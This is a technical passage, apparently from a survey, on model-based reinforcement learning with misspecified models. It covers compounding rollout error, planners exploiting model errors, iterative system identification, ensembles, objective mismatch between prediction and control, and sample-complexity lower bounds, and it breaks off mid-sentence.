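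The method can also become unstable. If targets have vanished from the simulated screen but remain on the real one, the model learns that targets appear out of nowhere, which makes its next rollouts worse. Talvitie's theory avoids this feedback by using a separate model for each step of the rollout. With a single model, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even when the model class contained a perfect model.

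### Rewards in impossible states

Impossible states also cause problems for the reward function. In the original Shooter with the smaller patches, the model cannot draw a target's explosion correctly. Talvitie compared three reward functions. The first was written by hand from the rules of the game and was correct on every real screen. But it checked for an exact explosion, so it missed the reward when a simulated bullet hit a target, and planning failed even with a dynamics model trained on its own outputs. The second was learned from real screens and did poorly. The third was trained on simulated screens, each paired with the reward the real game gave at that step, and planning with it did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

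The corresponding error bound adds up the discounted differences between real and simulated rewards, with no separate term for state errors. A rollout whose states are all wrong can therefore still be useful if its rewards are right. However, rewards may be much harder to predict than states, especially when they are rare.

### Multi-step and latent models

Another approach is to use a direct multi-step model, which takes the current state and a sequence of actions and outputs the state at the end, without feeding predictions back in. *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces multi-step models back to work by Richard Sutton in 1995. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) found that such a model led to better actions than a one-step model.

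The best model for multi-step prediction depends on misspecification, as Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved for linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. They compared an ordinary one-step model, a one-step model trained on its multi-step error, and a set of separate predictors for each number of steps ahead. When the models observe the full state, the problem is realizable and the ordinary one-step model needs the least data, followed by the one-step model trained on multi-step error. When the models observe only part of the state, they are misspecified, and with unlimited data the separate predictors have the lowest error and the ordinary one-step model has the highest.

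A rollout forces the k-step prediction to be the one-step prediction applied k times. This constraint is true and useful only if the one-step model is right. In one example, the true system has two variables whose disturbances eventually shrink to 0.9 of their size with each step, but the model receives only a noisy reading of one variable. The fitted one-step model multiplies a reading by 0.99 at each step, so after 100 steps its rollout still predicts roughly a third of the initial reading. The best prediction from that reading is almost zero, which a separate 100-step predictor gives correctly. That predictor still ignores earlier readings, so it removes only part of the error caused by the missing variable.

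Chunked models also remove the recursion. Song and colleagues train a network that predicts a whole block of future states in one call from the current state and a block of planned actions. The agent executes only the first action and then plans again. On a set of 19 simulated humanoid tasks, this method had the best average performance of the methods they compared. Diffusion models that generate all states of a trajectory together avoid step-by-step feedback in a similar way, but neither design gives the model information that its inputs lack.

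Other researchers keep the recursion and train the model on it. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) fitted the same network with different losses to recordings of the Mini Wheelbot, a balancing unicycle robot. Besides likelihood, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which also evaluates the whole predicted distribution but is less sensitive to large errors. The table gives median errors.

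| Training loss | Squared error after 1 step | Distance from real state after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, single steps | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| Likelihood, summed along real trajectories | 0.005 | 0.403 |
| CRPS, summed along real trajectories | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| Likelihood, on the model's own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| CRPS, on the model's own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 |

With either loss, training on rollouts doubled the one-step error and cut the 100-step error by roughly 90%. If the model class contained the true dynamics and there were enough data, the true model would be best by both measures. The trade-off therefore suggests misspecification, and Brunzema and colleagues do expect the robot's data to violate the model's assumptions of Gaussian noise and a fully observed state. As with Talvitie's method, the gain comes from choosing a different model from the same class. Rollout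 training with likelihood failed on all the chaotic systems that Brunzema and colleagues simulated, while the CRPS version stayed stable. They did not test whether the better predictions improve control.

Latent models predict a compact learned representation instead of the state. The quadrotor model of Rao and colleagues encodes the last half second of states and actions and applies its predictor recursively to the encoding. They measured compounding by dividing the error of a rollout by the error of the same model when it receives real states. After 60 steps, this ratio was about 1.4 for the latent model and 2.4 for a model that predicts states directly. The error grew by about 0.11 per step for the latent model and 0.23 for the direct one. The latent space may not account for all of the improvement, because the history contains information that a single state lacks and the training loss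 covers 20 steps.

A change in the model class made a larger difference. To control the quadrotor, the planner must convert the latent predictions back into positions and angles. In simulated tests, the average position error was 5.56 metres with a generic network for this step, compared with 8.80 metres for direct state prediction. When Rao and colleagues built the equations of motion into the conversion and let the network learn only corrections to them, the error fell to 1.43 metres. A latent model trained differently had an error of 1.53 metres with the same equations. In outdoor flights, the full system followed a circle with an error of 0.24 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for a controller that used direct state prediction. On the fastest course, the errors were 0.45 and 0.61 metres respectively.

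## Why planning seeks out the model's errors

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted return by the model's average error in the states that policy visits. But training controls only the average error on the recorded data. The planner then picks the policy with the highest predicted return, which favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. These policies often lead to states unlike those in the data, and the model's errors are largest there. Researchers call this model exploitation.

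### Selection by maximisation

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans using a model whose value estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. Ninety of the plans stay on ground that the training data cover. Each of these is worth 1, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten cross unfamiliar ground. Each of these is worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.

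The model is right on average about every plan, and it is accurate for 90% of them. Yet the robot will choose a worthless plan about two times in three, because at least one of the ten unfamiliar plans usually looks better than the best familiar plan, which looks worth about 1.25. A more thorough search makes the problem worse. With 100 unfamiliar plans, the robot would almost always choose one of them and expect it to earn about 2.5.

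*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one policy earns more than another under the model but less in reality. For finite problems, it proves that such pairs of policies exist in any sufficiently rich set of policies, including the set of all near-optimal ones. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies have the same value.

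Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in any state. If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11, no policy can beat another by more than 1 in the model and be worse by more than 1 in reality. If the model misplaces at most 0.1%, the limit rises to about 33.

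### Fitting once on a fixed dataset

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived guarantees that hold even if the model class is misspecified. They first analysed an agent that gathers data once, fits a model m and plans a policy π̂ with it. Let π′ be any policy we want to compare it with, such as the optimal one, and let J be the real expected return. Written in terms of rewards, their bound is

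J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + ½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) · γR/(1 − γ)² · ε

- ε_plan is the planner's own shortfall, measured by how much better π′ is than π̂ under the model.
- ε is the model's average error ‖m − p‖₁ over the training distribution μ.
- R is the difference between the largest and smallest one-step reward. The factor γR/(1 − γ)² converts errors in transitions into errors in return.
- c(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often π visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the training data.

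If a policy spends 20% of its time in a region that makes up 0.1% of the data, c is at least 200. If the model is completely wrong there, with an error of 2, the region adds only 0.002 to ε but 0.4 to the average error along the policy's path.

The factor c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee matching a policy that goes where the agent never explored. But c(π̂) depends on the policy the planner returns, which can't be known until the agent has fitted the model. Before then, the only safe assumption is the largest c of any policy the planner might return. Ross and Bagnell expect this worst case to be common in practice, since a planner tends to choose policies that visit a rarely explored region when the model underestimates its cost.

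Uniform exploration keeps the coverage factor c finite, but c then grows with the number of states and actions. If the data come from running an existing policy, c(π̂) can be infinite and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the loss equals it. More data reduces the model error ε only to that of the best model in the class, and the coverage factors still multiply the remaining error.

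### Adding data from each new policy

Their remedy adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for imitation learning:

1. Plan a policy with the current model.
2. Collect new transitions from the real environment, half from the exploration distribution and half by running the new policy.
3. Add them to all earlier data, refit the model and repeat.

At the end, the agent uses the best policy in the sequence, or picks one at random for each episode.

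The proof treats model fitting as an online learning problem. In each round, the learner commits to a model before it sees the data used to test it. A learner is "no-regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A learner that refits to all past data, with a suitable penalty on large parameters, is no-regret when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for linear models but not for neural networks.

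The unknown factor then drops out. In any round, the loss from model error depends on half the sum of two quantities: the model's error along the new policy's path and its error along that of π′. The second is at most c(π′) times the error on the exploration data. Since c(π′) is at least 1,

½ · (error on new policy's data) + ½ · c(π′) · (error on exploration data) ≤ c(π′) · (error on the mixed data)

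The no-regret property bounds the average error on the mixed data, so the best policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + c(π′) · γR/(1 − γ)² · (ε_class + ε_regret)

Here ε_plan is an average over rounds, ε_class is the lowest error that any single model in the class achieves on the data from all rounds, and ε_regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. If the learner uses maximum likelihood, the last bracket becomes the square root of twice the corresponding divergence.

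The two slot machines illustrate this for a misspecified model class. Playing B is optimal under the first model, so half of the first round's data are plays of B. The estimated success probability then falls from 0.82 to 0.46, and the agent declines. Exploration data, 90% of which come from machine A, slowly raise the estimate until it crosses 0.8 after about 34 rounds and the agent plays B again. The latest policy is therefore not always good, but the best policy in the sequence declines and loses nothing. A policy chosen at random from the sequence loses about 0.1 on average, compared with 3.5 for the agent that fits once.

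Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls, using linear models. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong random disturbances. One version of this task added a one-step control delay, which a model of the current state cannot represent. In the other task, the "nose-in funnel", the helicopter had to fly four full circles with its nose pointing at the centre. They tried three sources of exploration data: small random deviations from the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. For hovering, the agent collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, it collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds.

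Averaged over 20 repetitions, the iterative method beat fitting to exploration data alone on every task and with every source. For hovering, the iterative method always reached good performance, while fitting to exploration data alone did so with only one of the three sources in each version. The iterative method also eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller used a linearisation of the true dynamics that was less accurate away from the hover point.

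An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. Data from new policies gradually outnumber the expert's data, and the learner can settle on a model that fits its own mediocre behaviour. The even split in step 2 prevents this.

Only ε_class remains. As with the simulation lemma, even a small error allows a large loss in a long task. If planning succeeds, the agent is guaranteed to either find a good policy or learn that no model in the class fits the mixed data well.

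### Ensembles and pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot test its policies in the real environment. It has to avoid states where its model is unreliable. A common way to find them is to train an ensemble, several models with different random starting weights and resampled data. Where data are scarce, the members should extrapolate differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures their disagreement by the average squared distance of the M predictions from their mean m̄:

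u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖m_i(s, a) − m̄(s, a)‖²

MOPO (2020) plans with the reward R(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the penalty's strength. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that stays where u is small. MOReL, from the same year, ends a rollout in a heavily penalised state once the disagreement between its learned models passes a threshold.

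In practice, nobody can check that condition. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO instead uses a heuristic, the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) point out that existing offline methods rely on trials in the real environment to tune their settings, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

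These defences can still work well. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe a method that cuts off rollouts when disagreement becomes too high or too much uncertainty has accumulated. With it, the Mini Wheelbot learned to race after 11 minutes of real experience and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. But they say that disagreement indicates model error "assuming sufficient model capacity", and a misspecified model class lacks that capacity.

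Suppose we train an ensemble of single-probability models on 10,000 plays of the two slot machines. Their estimates will all be close to 0.82, with a typical spread of 0.004, but each will be wrong about B by 0.72. More data would shrink the spread but leave the error unchanged. *DEUP* (2021) notes more generally that an ensemble's spread does not account for errors that all its members share. Pessimism about unfamiliar states does not help either, since the agent has plenty of data on B.

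Predicted noise is sometimes a better warning. According to *JUCAL* (2026), when an ensemble's model class is too restricted, its misfit tends to show up as predicted noise, so MOPO's heuristic may penalise some states where the class fits badly. It would also penalise states that really are random, and it could not distinguish the two slot machines, because every member predicts the same noise for both.

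Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured a blind spot shared by three networks in a robot model. The networks predicted how a T-shaped block would move when pushed, using features from a fixed image encoder. On familiar data, their disagreement was a fair guide to the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 after 15 simulated steps. Making the floor slippery raised the error in the block's predicted position to 2.79 times its original level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its original level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its original level.

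The networks' predictions did not depend on how the block had been moving, so none of them could reflect the change in friction. The inputs included that motion, but it was of little use for prediction during training, when friction was constant. The failure therefore came from the training data rather than from a model class too small to represent the dynamics, but the effect on disagreement among the networks is the same. This evidence comes from one task, and the ensemble members were trained much less than the published model.

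### Training against the worst-case policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, build exploitation into the training objective. They look for the model whose worst error about any policy's value is smallest:

min over m of max over π of |V_π(p) − V_π(m)|

V_π(p) is the policy's real value and V_π(m) is its value under the model. For the two slot machines, this objective selects q = 0.1, so the agent declines. Dann and colleagues argue that under misspecification the objective selects the most useful model rather than the most likely one. Their example is a room with a television showing static. A small model trained by maximum likelihood may waste capacity on the static, but the static does not affect any policy's value, so the new objective ignores it.

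Their formal result shows only that the new objective does much better on some problems, and the opposite can also happen. Suppose that A now has the same payoffs as B, that B charges an additional fee of 2, and that the agent may play one machine once or decline. Playing A is truly worth 0.5 and playing B −5.5. The minimax objective balances its errors about the two at q = 0.5, where both look like losing bets, so the agent declines and forgoes 0.5. With maximum likelihood, q = 0.82 and the agent plays A, which is optimal. The minimax model is less accurate about A because its objective also counts the error about B, which no planner would choose.

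Finding the worst policy directly is hard, so Dann and colleagues use a bound. If the model's value function changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

|V_π(p) − V_π(m)| ≤ γK · E[Σ γ^t W(s_t, a_t)]

where π acts in the real environment and W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, the least average distance by which one must move probability to turn one into the other. The expectation on the right is the return of π in a problem with the real dynamics and W as its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for the policy that accumulates the most model error.

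The paper calls this an equivalence, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. A policy can accumulate large errors that cancel or have no effect on reward. For example, W counts errors in predicting television static in full, so a policy that maximises W may spend its time watching the screen. The practical method therefore loses part of the advantage claimed for the exact objective. To keep the search relevant, the implementation rewards the data-gathering policy for both model error and task success.

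In the first set of experiments, the initial training data contained few examples of sensitive situations such as ground contact and joint limits. The new method could then sample more data where its model was wrong, while the maximum likelihood baseline used only the initial data. The table gives root-mean-square prediction errors, averaged over five runs.

| System | Likelihood, all states | New method, all states | Likelihood, sensitive states | New method, sensitive states |
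|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

Because only one method received new data, the improvement may come from the data rather than the objective.

The second set of experiments tested control on four tasks: cart-pole balancing, cart-pole swing-up, a pendulum and a reaching arm. Both methods took a million steps in the real task, which was itself a physics simulation. The baseline gathered its data with a policy that maximised reward alone. The researchers then trained a fresh policy entirely inside each learned model. Policies from the new method's models came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those from the baseline's models failed on all but cart-pole balancing.

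The new method's final model, however, was a second network trained on the collected data with ordinary log loss. The experiment therefore supports seeking out data where the model is wrong, much as Ross and Bagnell's algorithm does, but it does not test whether the minimax objective picks a better model from a misspecified class. That test would require training a model with each objective on the same data, using a model class known to be too small.

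The method also needs access to the real environment throughout training, since W compares predictions with real outcomes. On a physical robot, this means deliberately steering into situations the model predicts badly. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when the agent has only a fixed dataset, but they did not investigate this.

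## Objective mismatch between prediction and control

Dann and colleagues changed the training objective because a model can predict well on average and still lead a planner to choose poor actions. Most agents still train the model by maximum likelihood, which ignores reward, and then use the model to plan for reward.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the conflict between prediction and control in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Let L(m) be the average log-likelihood of a model m, and J(m) the real return of the policy that the planner derives from it. There is a mismatch if L and J rank models differently, so that one model predicts better than another but yields a lower return. A learner that picks the model with the highest L may then miss a model with a higher J.

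*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ranking can go wrong in two ways. An agent may exploit the few mistakes of an accurate model, or it may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

### Mismatch and misspecification

Objective mismatch is a disagreement between the objectives of prediction and control, so it can occur even when the model class is not misspecified. Suppose each model of the two slot machines has a separate success probability for each machine, so the class contains the truth (0.9 for A and 0.1 for B). One model in this class gives A 0.9 and B 0.85, and another gives A 0.6 and B 0.1. The first predicts better, with an average divergence from the truth of 0.14 nats against 0.20, but it leads the agent to play B, which loses 3.5 on average. The second leads the agent to decline to play B.

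With little data, this disagreement can reduce reward even though the class is realizable. If the records contain a single play of B and it succeeded, maximum likelihood sets B's probability to 1 and the agent plays B. As the data on both machines grows without limit, the estimates converge to the true values and the loss of reward vanishes. L and J still rank imperfect models differently, but both rank the true model first, as long as the planner finds the best policy. If the class is misspecified, the loss of reward can persist, as it does when the model assigns both machines the same probability.

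### An older idea in control engineering

Control engineers made this point decades ago. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) argues that an exact model is the best one for every use, but that the quality of an approximate model should depend on its intended application. In its example, the output y of the real system follows dy/dt = u − y, where u is the input, and the model is dy/dt = u. Under a constant input of 1, the real output levels off at 1 while the model's output grows without bound, so the model predicts badly. But under strong feedback, u = −100y, the real output decays at a rate of 101 and the model predicts a rate of 100, which is accurate enough to design the controller.

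A model can fit recorded data well and still produce a controller that fails on the real system. For example, if the real system responds with a delay of 0.05 time units, a model without the delay will fit slowly varying recordings well, but feedback that stabilizes the model can make the real system unstable.

Engineers began to treat model fitting and controller design as a joint problem around 1990, and Gevers cites an estimate of about 1,500 papers on the topic between 1991 and 2003. The right model depends on the controller, and the controller depends on the model. Engineers therefore alternate between refitting the model to data gathered with the latest controller and redesigning the controller, much as Ross and Bagnell's algorithm does. Gevers warns that these schemes do not always converge.

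### Likelihood against reward

Lambert and colleagues measured the mismatch with PETS, an agent that plans by the cross-entropy method, using neural networks that predict a distribution over next states. They trained 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared each model's average reward over ten trials with its likelihood on expert data, on-policy data from PETS, and transitions spread over the whole state space.

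| Data for measuring likelihood | Correlation with reward, cart-pole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Full state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On the cart-pole, the correlation weakens as the data move away from expert behaviour. The half-cheetah does not follow this pattern. Its models fall into two groups on expert data, and Lambert and colleagues link this split to an unrecoverable failure in early trials.

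"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" argues that model likelihood and reward would be perfectly correlated if the usual assumptions held, but this is too strict a test. Cart-pole reward levels off at about 180, so models that reach this level can differ in likelihood but not in reward. Accuracy over the whole state space also matters little for a task that uses only part of it. The paper's method of computing likelihood weakened the correlation too, because a single outlier can dominate a random batch of transitions. With batches of consecutive transitions from one trajectory, likelihood tracked reward somewhat more closely on both tasks.

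The mismatch also appears within a single training run. On cart-pole data covering the full state space, reward peaked and later fell, while validation loss (the error on held-out data) was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the data. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have produced a worse controller. However, the error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so it could serve as a warning in simple tasks. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes the same problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, where the planner's return could rise and then collapse while validation loss and multi-step prediction error kept improving.

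Lambert and colleagues tested how much reward could fall without a loss of likelihood by deliberately damaging a good model, which earned a reward of 176 on the cart-pole task. An evolutionary search changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce reward while heavily penalising any drop in likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher than before. Because the search was designed to find a bad controller, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one, but it does show that selecting models by likelihood cannot rule one out.

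None of these experiments establishes that the networks were too small to represent the dynamics. With finite data, mismatch can occur either way.

### Reweighting the training data

Data that are irrelevant to the task can slow learning. When Lambert and colleagues added up to 20,000 random transitions to the cart-pole agent's training data, it learned more slowly. They therefore tried giving less weight to errors far from the path that matters. Their weight for a transition is

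ω = c · e^(−d)

where d is the distance from its state and action to the nearest point on an expert trajectory, and c is a scaling constant.

This raised the reward with small training sets, but results became more variable with larger ones. Training only on points very close to the expert trajectory made the agent worse, because its partly random planner led it into states where the model was inaccurate.

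The method requires the optimal trajectory in advance, which is what the agent is trying to find. Weighting by reward instead would not solve this, because reward is often highest near the goal, so the model would be accurate there but poor in the states leading to it. Lambert and colleagues suggest alternating between estimating the trajectory and estimating the model, but leave this to future work.

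In a realizable problem with unlimited data, any positive weights lead to the same model, because the true model fits best everywhere. If the model class is misspecified, the weights determine which model is selected. In the slot machine example, fitting q only to the plays of B changes the decision.

### Moving the error while keeping its size

The correlations in the cart-pole and half-cheetah experiments do not show why some accurate models lead to poor control. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested one possible cause by choosing which parts of the state a model gets wrong. In their 8 × 8 gridworld, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe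 distractors, such as a colour and a randomly moving object.

Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error, is

E[(1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j · (z_tj − s_tj)²]

where z_tj and s_tj are the simulated and real values of the j-th number at step t, and H is 10 steps. The weights w_j sum to 1 and are zero for the distractors. Total error uses equal weights for all twelve numbers.

Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with separate noise levels for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They tested every model with the same planner in the same environment, so only the amount and location of the error could affect success. The table shows five of the models, with relevant noise measured in grid cells and irrelevant noise on a scale from 0 to 1.

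| Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The second and fifth models differ by 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. Across 55 models, including seven learned neural networks, success rate had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error.

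Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original version but only 82% of the time in this one. A model with similar noise on another distractor stayed at 97%.

This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from a very favourable setting. The planner ignores the distractors and scores predicted states with the exact optimal value function, so irrelevant noise cannot affect its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the result is true by definition. They also knew which numbers were relevant. When they estimated relevance from data instead, about 40% of the weight fell on distractors, and the correlation with success weakened to −0.24, no stronger than the correlation for total error. Adding even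 one distractor to the list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation among the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45.

Neither measure ranked the seven learned networks reliably. One network, trained only on the relevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error but succeeded 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. In a separate test, a network was trained on random behaviour, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, and the agent never reached the goal. An error on one decisive event can be hidden in an average over states, even when that average includes only the relevant numbers.

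### Predictable distractions

Irrelevant detail can also make the learner choose a worse model. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves this for a choice between two actions. Under action k, the reward is 1 with probability q_k and 0 otherwise, and the outcome also contains d irrelevant bits, each equal to 1 with probability m_k. A model in the class has to use one probability for the reward and all the irrelevant bits of an action. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood sets it to

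(q_k + d · m_k)/(1 + d)

Suppose two actions yield reward with probabilities q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.2, and each of d irrelevant bits is 1 with probability m₁ = 0.4 under the first action and m₂ = 0.5 under the second. With nine irrelevant bits, the fitted values are 0.44 and 0.47, so the agent picks the worse action. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that this happens whenever d(m₂ − m₁) exceeds q₁ − q₂, which here means more than six irrelevant bits.

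In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) found a similar effect in image-based control. They placed a running cheetah in front of a background of coloured squares that depended only on elapsed time and the agent's previous action. The background was therefore fully predictable but useless for the task. DreamerV3, an agent whose model learns to reconstruct images, reproduced the background well but blurred or lost the cheetah. Its score fell from 521 without the background to 158 with it. The score of the model-free agent DrQv2, which learns its image features together with its policy, fell less, from 736 to 565.

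When the same backgrounds appeared in random order, DreamerV3 still learned an effective policy. A model cannot reduce its loss by learning to predict random backgrounds, so these take up less of its capacity. Hutson and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity, which would make it a case of misspecification. But the background also fills much more of the image than the cheetah, so the loss would give it more weight even in a network large enough to model both.

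Their remedy weights each pixel's error by how strongly the policy's action depends on that pixel. This alone raised the score to 379. The full method, which also averages the weights over whole objects and discourages the image encoder from storing the previous action, reached 383. Discouraging the encoder from storing the previous action, without any weighting, raised the score to 324, which means that a decision-aware loss isn't needed for much of the improvement. Each score is the average of only three runs.

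### When better prediction goes with better control

Recent benchmarks for robot models score prediction and control separately. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score and applied it to 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human judgements, 0.600 with the value of the model's synthetic data for training a robot, and 0.360 with success when the model planned the robot's actions. The two robot tests covered only six models, too few to distinguish either of the lower correlations from zero.

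*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that visual quality did not guarantee success in tasks such as moving around to identify a partly hidden object. However, success rose with the similarity between the image a model predicted for an action and the image the agent then observed. The paper calls this similarity controllability, but it also measures predictive accuracy. Further training on actions and their observed results raised one model's success rate from 56.8% to 61.0%. In *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025), too, the model with better simulation quality led to better planning on manipulation tasks.

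These results are compatible with mismatch. Prediction error is a good guide to control when the models being compared make similar kinds of errors. In the gridworld, if irrelevant noise stays at zero, total error ranks the models as well as decision-relevant error. The same may hold for versions of one network trained on increasing amounts of data. The cart-pole correlations suggest that it also helps to measure error in the states the planner will visit. But beyond some point, more accuracy no longer changes decisions. Reducing the relevant noise from 0.35 to 0.1 grid cells raised success from 37% to 97%, and removing the remaining noise did not raise it further.

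*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces the theoretical argument for likelihood to Bayesian reinforcement learning. An agent that tracks the probability of every candidate model and plans with all of them loses nothing by learning from one-step transitions. But such planning is generally intractable, and the guarantee assumes that the true model is among the candidates.

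### Four kinds of remedy

Wei and colleagues group the remedies in 46 papers into four kinds. Distribution correction adjusts for training data that come from an inaccurate model or an outdated policy. Control-as-inference derives the objectives for the model and the policy from a single probabilistic inference problem. Value-equivalence methods, the most common group, learn models that yield the same value estimates as the real environment. Differentiable planning embeds the planner in a differentiable program, so that gradients can train the model and the policy on the same objective.

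## How many samples learning needs when the function class is only approximately right

The remedies for objective mismatch change which function an agent picks from an imperfect class. A separate question is whether the agent can find a good policy from a manageable number of samples when some function in the class is within a small error e of the truth for every state and action.

In supervised learning, if a learner fits a linear function of d features to n random examples, and some such function is within e of the truth everywhere, the average squared error on new examples from the same source is of order d/n + e². Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) point out in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that this works because the error is averaged over the distribution that supplied the data. An agent, however, is looking for the best action, which its data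 may hardly include.

### A reward hidden in a tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that a good representation is not always enough for such an agent to learn from few samples. In their environment, the agent starts at the top of a tree and moves left or right at each step. The tree has H levels, and the last level contains 2^(H−1) leaves. Entering one particular leaf gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. Without further information, the agent can only try the leaves one by one.

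The agent does have further information, in the form of features. Each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, which could be the last layer of a pre-trained network. The agent predicts action values with linear functions θ · φ(s, a), where an action value is the expected return from taking an action and then following a given policy. Ideally, such a function would let the agent generalise from the leaves it has tried to the others. Du and colleagues built features that allow an accurate approximation but give no hint about where the reward is:

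1. For each state, draw a random vector of length 1 with d/2 entries. Use it as the first half of φ(s, a) if the action is "left" and as the second half if it is "right", and fill the other half with zeros.
2. Check that all these vectors are nearly orthogonal, with inner products between −e and e. Only d vectors can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with d·e². With 5,000 entries, the inner product of two random vectors is typically only about 0.014.
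3. At each level, exactly one state-action pair lies on the path to the reward. Its optimal action value is 1, and all others are 0. Set θ equal to the feature vector of that pair. The prediction is then 1 for that pair and within e of 0 for all others.

Wherever the reward is, some linear function is therefore within e of the optimal values. The same construction works for the values of every other policy. But the features do not depend on the reward's location, so the agent still has to search. To return a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9, it needs a number of trajectories of at least

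min(number of states, 2^H, exp(d·e²/16))

up to a constant factor. The last term limits how deep a tree the features can cover with error e. It reaches 2^H when e is about 3.3·√(H/d), so the threshold for the full exponential cost is of order √(H/d).

With d = 10,000 and e = 0.1, the exponent d·e²/16 is 6.25. The features can cover a tree with 9 levels and 256 leaves, in which the agent needs at least 230 trajectories. This is manageable, and the bound stays at a few hundred in deeper trees. With e = 0.2, the exponent is 25. The features can then cover a tree with 36 levels and 34 billion leaves, in which the agent needs about 31 billion trajectories. A function that predicts 0 for every leaf in this tree has an average squared error of one in 34 billion on random leaves. That would be an excellent result in supervised learning, but the function doesn't help the agent find the reward.

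### The same bound for approximately linear dynamics

For model-based learning, Du and colleagues assume that transitions and rewards are approximately linear in the features. There are vectors ψ(s′) and β such that

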